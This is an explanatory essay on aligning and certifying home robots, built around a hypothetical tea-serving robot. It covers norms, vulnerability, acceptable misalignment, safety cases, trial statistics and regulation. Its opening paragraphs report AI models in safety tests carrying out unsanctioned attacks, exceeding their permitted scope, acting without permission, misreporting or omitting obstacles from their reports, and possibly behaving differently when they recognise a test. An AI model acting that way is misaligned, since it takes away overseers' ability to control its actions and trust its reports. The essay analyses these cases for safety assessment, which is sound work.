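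The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, for example because it concluded that the action was harmless. The institute stressed that the simulations lacked OpenAI's usual safeguards, and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised them as simulations.

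In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, and sometimes failed to report its actions accurately. But according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, it was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up too easily.

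Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but according to the safety report, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it also restricts what models can access during training and monitors what they do.

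The percentages don't apply to robots. The British tests concerned computer attacks, and a software agent can easily try thousands of commands, while a tea robot has one body and moves slowly in front of witnesses. The network that moves its arm also learned largely by copying people, who seldom recorded themselves breaking rules.

This type of failure could carry over to robots, though. Many robots now use a general reasoning model as their planner. If that model treats a rule as an obstacle to finishing the job, it may do so whether it is operating a computer or a robot. Robey's prompts worked on robots for the same reason they work on chatbots. Developers have also begun to reward robots for completing tasks, which gives robots an incentive to cut corners unless the reward penalises doing so. A builder can check for this by giving the robot a job it can finish only by breaking a rule,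 such as making tea when the only clean mugs are in a bedroom it may not enter. The robot should report that it can't do the job.

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant needs autonomy, creativity and the ability to revise its plans, because otherwise it would constantly need instructions. These abilities would also let it deceive, disobey and do harm, so he thinks the conflict between usefulness and safety is unavoidable. His argument is convincing about what such a robot could do, but every human carer has the same abilities and most don't abuse them. Minai also lists motivation to pursue goals of its own, which a robot that brings tea on request hardly needs.

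### Teaching norms instead of values

Several researchers have proposed additions to these capabilities. Scheutz wants to build moral reasoning into the part of a robot's software that chooses actions. He would also align robots with norms instead of values. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, he says that people should speak of "norm alignment" because machines don't have values. For example, holding an open umbrella over his head during a meeting would break a social norm but offend nobody's values. He would start a robot with the law and broad principles, such as not stealing and being polite, and let it learn local norms in the place where it works.

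Norms have a practical advantage because a builder can observe whether people knock before entering a bedroom, then test whether the robot does. Scheutz has patented a system that copies a robot's software and tests the copy in simulation against a set of norms. If the copy fails, the system can override the robot's planned action or shut the robot down. His laboratory's robots also check who is giving an order and accept new facts only from trusted people, which would make some kinds of misuse harder.

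However, norms leave out much of what matters to the mother, and some are bad. In a household where everyone talks over her, a robot that picks up the local norm will ignore her too. To recognise that this norm is wrong, the designers need some standard beyond what people usually do. The point about machines having no values is also weaker than it seems, since Gabriel accepts that in practice an AI system would align with people's beliefs about value. Just as the robot doesn't need to feel embarrassed about the umbrella, it doesn't need to hold those beliefs itself.

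### Giving the robot something to lose

A more radical proposal is to give robots a reason to care. In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors. These robots would keep their own condition within safe limits, as a living body does with its temperature, so things could go well or badly for the robot itself. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues went further in 2023. According to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024), they argue that preventing antisocial behaviour in AI requires a form of artificial empathy based on vulnerability, meaning the capacity to suffer.

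In the button experiment's terms, vulnerability gives the robot a q_e that matters to it, but that alone produces the competitive robot. In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and Man tested what else is needed, using simulated agents that had to keep themselves in good condition. An agent that could only observe its partner's condition didn't learn to help. It did learn to help when the partner's distress also worsened its own condition. This is some of the most direct evidence that understanding someone's needs is separate from acting on them, although the simulated worlds were very simple.

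The designer therefore has to add the link between the robot's condition and the person's, and choose its strength. In Winfield's example of the woman walking towards a hole, bumping into her exposes the robot and the woman to 4 points of danger each, while standing still exposes the robot to none and the woman to 10. If the robot counts her danger k times as much as its own, it will bump into her only when 4 + 4k is less than 10k, which means k must be above about 0.67. A robot that gives her danger half the weight of its own would let her fall. If its own danger didn't count, it would bump into her for any positive k.

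Fernandez and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that making AI conscious would make it safe. Even if consciousness is necessary for understanding human values, it may not be enough, because equally conscious people often fail to understand each other's values. A machine that could suffer might also become disillusioned, as overworked nurses and therapists sometimes do, or decide that people would be better off with less freedom. Fernandez and colleagues recommend that nobody intentionally build conscious AI, partly because it might suffer. Advocates of vulnerability can answer that a robot with no stake in anything has no reason of its own to be good in situations its instructions don't cover. But a designer could build that reason into its goals without making it able to suffer.

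### Accepting some misalignment

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argue that robots which keep learning new skills and goals can never be fully aligned. Somebody has to choose the values, and may not represent everyone affected. A short list of values leaves too much open, while a long one contains conflicts. Values also change over time, and engineers may not manage to encode them with all their exceptions. Even a closely aligned robot might still learn something that people find unacceptable.

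They therefore suggest asking when the remaining misalignment is acceptable, and compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall however well it is designed, so the builders limit the height of the equipment and put soft ground underneath. They want a robot's remaining risk to be limited and justified, and people's assessment of it to stay open to revision. Minai's "bounded alignment" is similar in that the robot's behaviour should be acceptable almost always and to almost everyone. But a frequency alone isn't much use to someone building a robot, because it doesn't separate minor failures from serious ones. If the tea robot does 20 jobs a day and 99.9% of them are acceptable, it does something unacceptable about every 50 days, which might mean moving a crossword or giving a second dose of pills.

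One difficulty is that the people who accept a risk may not be the ones who bear it. The daughter gets free afternoons and the manufacturer gets paid, but the mother is the one who gets tea spilled on her. So the earlier question of who has the authority to choose values also applies to accepting risks. A learning robot's risks are also harder to predict than a playground's, because playground builders know how children fall, while van Lier and colleagues themselves stress that nobody knows what a learning robot will pick up.

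Their approach can still deal with this, because a designer can often limit the damage without predicting the mistake. Soft ground cushions every kind of fall. Similarly, letting the tea cool first makes a spill less harmful, whether the cause is a bad grip, a wrong label or a goal that nobody intended.

### Doubts about alignment itself

Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, goes further and calls the attempt to solve alignment misguided. He argues that alignment isn't well defined, that it can't be solved even when it is defined, and that solving it wouldn't necessarily prevent harm. He still considers alignment an important form of risk control.

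In support of the first claim, he points out that an AI system may change the values by which people later judge it. If the tea robot brings every cup, the mother may stop making tea herself and come to prefer being served. The robot's record of her preferences will then indicate that serving her was right from the start. He also warns against calling a system misaligned just because something went wrong, since an aligned system can cause an accident and a misaligned one can avoid accidents by luck. Builders should therefore write down the robot's intended aims before it starts work. People can do this without agreeing on every value, much as doctors treat patients without an agreed definition of health.

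The second claim relies partly on mathematical results. Checking even simple properties of some neural networks can take impractically long in the worst case, and for sufficiently general programs no procedure can decide every case. But Großmann acknowledges that these results concern general guarantees for open-ended use, and that people can achieve narrow, well-specified aims under restricted conditions. Engineers already do this when they limit a machine to situations they can check. For the tea robot, "never move a hot mug within half a metre of a face" is much easier to verify than "act in accordance with human values".

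His third claim is that well-aligned systems can still produce a bad result once people and institutions respond to them. The tea robot might do exactly what mother and daughter want, and the daughter might then visit less often because her mother no longer seems to need her. No test of the robot would detect this. For one household, a designer could reasonably reply that the robot has done its job and the visits are the family's affair. But if thousands of families make the same choice, and care services cut home visits because robots now provide the tea, the mother may lose company that neither she nor her daughter decided to give up.

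## Judging whether a robot is ready for a given job

One household can't decide how care services will respond to robots, but it can decide whether this robot should carry this tea. A builder or buyer can reach that decision in six steps:

1. Define the operating domain.
2. List the hazards that remain within it.
3. Set a tolerable failure rate for each degree of harm.
4. Test the robot against those rates.
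5. Write down the argument that the robot is safe enough, and have somebody attack it.
6. Keep watching after release, and withdraw permission if the record gets worse.

A test result means little until someone has defined the job, though people often start with the tests. A thousand deliveries without error on a flat floor don't show whether a robot can work in a home with a step between the kitchen and the living room.

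### Writing down the job

The tea robot's domain might be one flat on a single floor, with the lights on, the mother at home and at most two adult visitors. The robot carries drinks only in a mug with a lid, and moves no faster than 0.25 m/s within two metres of anyone. The description should also cover what the robot does when a condition no longer holds. If the grandson arrives, for example, the robot puts the mug down out of his reach and serves no more hot drinks until he leaves.

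A robot can only respect a limit it can detect. If it may only work in rooms without children, it must be able to recognise a child, including one asleep under a blanket. A robot therefore needs some capabilities even in a smaller domain, unless people or physical barriers enforce the limit, as when a closed door keeps a robot out of a bedroom however badly it sees.

The law will soon require some machines to have a defined domain. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, bars the control systems of autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour" from causing actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". This is a problem for companies selling robots that attempt whatever their owners ask, because the maker has to define the tasks first.

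### Making the robot better or the job smaller

If the robot isn't good enough for the job, the builder can improve its capabilities or shrink the job until it needs fewer of them. Shrinking is usually quicker. A robot that handles only 12 kinds of object has 66 possible pairs to check for hazards, instead of the 19,900 in a whole home, and two people could do that in an afternoon. Every restriction has a price, though:

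| Restriction | What the robot no longer has to do well | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed route and one drop-off table | Find its way, or guess where she wants the mug | No help when she is in bed |
| Daughter supervises | Notice unusual hazards | Uses up the free time it was meant to give her |
| Remote operator | Handle unfamiliar situations alone | Wages, delays, and a stranger who can see into the home |
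| Light, slow machine | Predict people's movements precisely | Lifts little, and a 12-metre trip takes 48 seconds instead of 12 |

Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots in the 1980s, is a prominent advocate of restriction. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He expected nobody to certify such robots to share space with people until someone designs a much safer kind. His main concern is the energy a robot releases when it falls. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass and a centre of mass twice as high, so its fall releases 16 times the energy.

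Brooks has a commercial interest in this view because he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, but that doesn't affect whether his physical argument is correct. Agility is challenging his prediction with Digit 5.

The company 1X combined two of the restrictions in the table when it opened orders for NEO, a home humanoid, in October 2025. NEO weighs about 30 kg, and owners can book a remote operator to guide it through chores it hasn't learned. If each robot needs help with one of its 20 daily jobs and each call takes three minutes, an operator on an eight-hour shift could serve 160 robots, provided the calls were evenly spaced. But calls bunch at mealtimes. An operator watching video delayed by a third of a second also can't stop a mug that is already slipping.

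Developers of generalist robots reasonably object that enough restrictions would leave an expensive machine that does little more than carry things. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots that are too quick to hand over control can overwhelm their operators and undermine the purpose of general autonomy. Families also need help most when something unusual happens, and restricting a robot to a narrow domain excludes those situations.

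A sensible compromise is to start a robot on a small job and expand the job as evidence accumulates. For example, Waymo's driverless taxis carried passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix for years before the company offered freeway trips in several cities in November 2025. This approach delays the benefits, but it lets people judge each expansion by the robot's record in the previous job.

### Listing hazards and deciding how often each may happen

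Under the European Union's regulation, a manufacturer must identify the hazards from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and then reduce the risks. It must first remove the hazard by design if possible, then add protective measures, and only then warn the user. For the tea robot, this means first having it serve cooler tea, then adding a spill detector, and finally printing a warning on the mug.

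Engineers in the chemical industry find hazards by applying guide words to each step of a process. A builder can do the same with "put the mug on the side table":

- "No" suggests that the robot keeps hold of the mug and the mother tries to pull it free.
- "Early" suggests that it lets go before the mug is resting on the table.
- "More" suggests that it pushes down hard enough to tip the table.
- "Other than" suggests that it puts the mug on her hand.

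The method still misses hazards that nobody in the room can imagine, so the mother and her carers should take part.

The builder then decides how often each kind of harm is tolerable. The figures below are invented, except that the last row uses a guideline from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable. They assume 20 jobs a day, three of them hot drinks.

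| Harm | Tolerated rate | Average interval in one home | Clean trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plate | 1 in 50 jobs | 2.5 days | 150 |
| Broken cup | 1 in 1,000 jobs | 50 days | 3,000 |
| Minor burn | 1 in 10,000 hot drinks | 9 years | 30,000 |
| Death | 1 in 7.3 billion jobs | 1 million years | 22 billion |

One minor burn every nine years may seem acceptable to one family, but at that rate, robots in 10,000 homes would cause about three burns a day. Manufacturers and regulators should therefore consider the total number of injuries across the fleet before they agree to an acceptable rate.

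Nobody can run 22 billion trials, so for the worst harms the builder has to rely on design, such as motors too weak to crush anyone and tea too cool to scald badly.

### How much a clean record proves

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. If the robot fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

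(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A robot that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. One robot delivering three hot drinks a day would need 27 years to complete them. Ten robots in a laboratory, each making a delivery every five minutes, could finish in under 11 days, but their results would be little evidence of how reliably they would work in people's homes.

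The test is also hard to pass. A robot that burns someone once in 100,000 deliveries is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. After one failure the team needs about 47,000 trials in total, and after two about 63,000. If the engineers change the software to fix the fault, the earlier trials were, strictly speaking, of a different robot. The engineers may still count some of those trials, but only if they can argue that the change couldn't have affected the rest of the robot's behaviour.

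Builders can reduce the number of trials by staging the dangerous moments. Suppose that nearly all burns happen when the mother reaches for the mug while the robot is still moving, and that she does this in one delivery out of 100. The robot needs to fail in fewer than one in 100 of these encounters, and showing this takes 300 trials without a failure, using a dummy and cold water. This approach works only if the builders have found the dangerous moments and know how often those moments occur.

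The capabilities also have to work together. If a job needs five capabilities that each work 99% of the time, and their failures are independent, the robot succeeds in 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of jobs. At 20 jobs a day, it fails about once a day. If the same situations cause all five to fail, the success rate could be as high as 99%.

Two safeguards that back each other up and each miss 1% of hazards will together miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but 1 in 100 if they fail in the same situations. The team could therefore claim a very low combined miss rate after 300 clean trials of each safeguard, but only if it can justify treating their failures as independent. The mug that looked empty would undermine that assumption, because every module relied on the same camera.

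### What simulations and written tests can add

Sinha and colleagues conclude that a safety case for a generalist robot has to rely on question-and-answer tests, simulation and a limited number of real trials, because testing dangerous behaviour in the real world is itself unsafe. They see making these substitutes trustworthy enough as a central problem.

Question-and-answer tests cost little to run and can cover hazards too dangerous to stage, such as a toddler with a pill. A low score is a good reason to reject a robot's planning model, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the questions usually point out the hazard and the tests are small. Even a perfect score on the ASIMOV injury questions, which have 163 human labels, would be consistent with a true error rate of 1.8%.

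Simulators can run thousands of deliveries overnight, but their spills may not match real ones. One remedy is to run some situations both ways and use the difference as a correction. Suppose a robot spills in 2.4% of 10,000 simulated deliveries. The team repeats 200 of them with a real robot, which spills ten times (5%), while the simulator had predicted four spills (2%). The corrected estimate is then

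2.4% + (5% − 2%) = 5.4%

The large simulated sample adds information because it indicates the 200 chosen situations were slightly easier than average. Apurva Badithela and colleagues developed a method of this kind in 2025, with guaranteed confidence intervals, and found that it reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%.

The saving is small because the number of paired runs limits how far the simulator can be trusted, and this limit matters more when failures are rare. Even if the simulator and the real robot had agreed in all 200 pairs, under the 3/n rule the simulator could still miss real spills in up to 1.5% of deliveries. A million more simulated runs wouldn't lower that figure. Simulation is therefore much better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare, and a builder gets the most from it by recreating its worst results with a real robot.

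### What driverless taxis have shown so far

Driverless taxis have a safety record long enough to judge, unlike any home robot. A 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove without anyone at the wheel, up to January 2025. The researchers compared Waymo's crashes, taken from reports that companies must file with the American regulator NHTSA, with human crash rates on similar roads in the same cities.

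Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but these are so rare that the interval ran from roughly 40% to 99%. The study found no type of crash in which the cars did significantly worse than people.

Insurance records also suggest that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo reported in 2024 that the cars had led to two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo later reported on its website that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

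Critics have several reasons for caution. Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote the main studies, and the company supplied the mileage. NHTSA publishes crash reports but no official crash rate to settle the comparison. Police never hear about many of human drivers' minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate the number. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. The figures also combine many versions of the software, and the peer-reviewed study covers a period before Waymo opened freeway trips to the public.

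These objections could reduce the advantage, but probably couldn't remove it for ordinary injury crashes, where the gap is large and two kinds of record agree. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would average about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles, and would have none 22% of the time. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show it was at least as safe as human drivers. A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens not to end in a collision, such as when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

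Home robots start from a worse position. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit says humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the infrastructure for learning from failures. iMerit has an interest in selling such services, but the gap is real. Police and insurers have counted car crashes for generations, while hardly anyone records how often human carers spill tea. To claim its robot is safer than a carer, a manufacturer will first have to collect those figures.

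### Arguing the case

The fifth step is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the robot is acceptably safe for its stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires one. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led its drafting. The standard sets no pass mark, so developers must explain why their evidence is enough.

Part of the tea robot's case might look like this:

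| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tea is below 54 °C when it reaches her | Two temperature sensors, checked every morning | Both sensors read the cooler tea near the rim |
| The robot stops before touching her | Braking tests, some with a blanket over the dummy's legs | She is lying on the floor, where nobody tested it |
| It stops serving when a child arrives | 300 clean staged arrivals with child-sized dummies | Real children run, crawl and hide |
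| The filter works when the planner fails | Separate sensors and computers | Both use the same label for the mug |

The last column is the most useful because it shows the team what to test next. Without it, a safety case can end up justifying a decision somebody has already made. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The builder should therefore pay somebody outside the team to look for flaws in the safety case, and give that person the power to delay the release.

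### Which rules apply

At the end of 2026, none of the main rules is a readiness test for a robot like this one. ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (February 2025), excludes consumer products, service robots and any place open to the public. A home-robot builder can use its contact limits but can't claim that the standard covers the robot.

The relevant standard, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. It covers wrong decisions by the robot, and lets a maker either make the decisions more reliable or limit the harm a wrong one can do, which amounts to choosing between improving the robot and narrowing its job. A draft of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has clauses on autonomous decisions, physical contact, people's awareness of the robot and the display of its status. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 and still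 listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026.

Existing safety standards leave a gap for robots that have to balance. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill this gap, but in June 2026 it was only a committee draft. It will apply only to workplaces closed to the public, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls, so it would not have covered the remote-controlled humanoids that kicked children at public shows.

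The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. According to the European Parliament, outside assessors will have to check safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. People may disagree about whether this includes a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

The European Union's regulation also requires autonomous machines of this kind, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are going to do and why. This is the closest any of these rules comes to Kuniyoshi's demands. But the machine only has to communicate with "operators", and the mother may not count as one if her daughter gives the instructions. The regulation also excludes household appliances that already fall under European rules for electrical or radio equipment. If a home robot counts as one, these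 requirements may apply to a warehouse robot but not to the tea robot. A manufacturer should settle this with a lawyer before designing the robot.

The EU's AI Act would have applied its requirements for high-risk systems directly to AI safety components in machines. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves such components without specific AI rules for two years. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) indicates that the general safety requirements for machines still apply in full. Both are right, but the general requirements barely cover training data or how often a learned detector may miss a person.

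Other parts of the AI Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This would cover a robot that exploits an old woman's age to talk her out of her savings. Since August 2026, makers have had to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

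China's industry ministry set up a standards committee for humanoid robots in 2025, and in early 2026 it published a framework that ranges from components to safety and ethics. The framework is mainly a plan for standards that are not yet written. China is also introducing a registry of individual humanoids, which can help investigators trace a robot after an accident but does not show that a registered robot is competent.

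The rules cover the capabilities very unevenly:

| Capability | Closest requirement | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Robust interaction | Limits and tests for force, speed, stopping and stability | Learned policies in unfamiliar homes |
| Common sense | The maker must foresee hazards and misuse | Whether the robot recognises a hazard itself |
| Self-monitoring | Faults must not lead to danger | Whether its confidence matches its accuracy |
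| Communication | Status displays; in Europe, an explanation of planned actions | Whether the stated reason drove the action |
| Understanding intentions | In Europe, an appropriate response to people | Whether it infers what someone wants |

A certificate can be good evidence that the robot will stop when it should but still be almost no evidence that it will understand an instruction like "clear the table". The builder has to supply the rest of the evidence in the safety case.

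### Watching the robot after release

Sinha and colleagues recommend evaluating robots continuously, as is done in autonomous driving, and measuring failures of different severity separately. The European Union's regulation will support this by requiring that autonomous machines can record the data behind their safety decisions, and that makers keep that data for a year. Makers will also have to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

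The manufacturer should decide before release how many failures will stop the service, because it will be tempted to explain each one away. If the tolerated rate is one burn in 10,000 hot drinks, it should expect about three in the first 30,000. At that rate, the chance of eight or more is only about 1%, so eight would be a reasonable point to suspend hot drinks in every home. A single serious scald should also be enough to suspend them.

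Near misses give an earlier warning than injuries do. A lid may come loose or a grip may slip by a centimetre dozens of times for each burn, so a bad software update shows up in the near-miss figures within days. The robot should record near misses automatically, and the manufacturer should send updates to a few homes first.

The robot can also become unsuitable without changing. If the mother has a stroke and loses strength in one hand, the robot will still put the mug down where it did in the tests, on the side she can no longer use. The family should review the description of the job after every hospital stay, and otherwise every few months.
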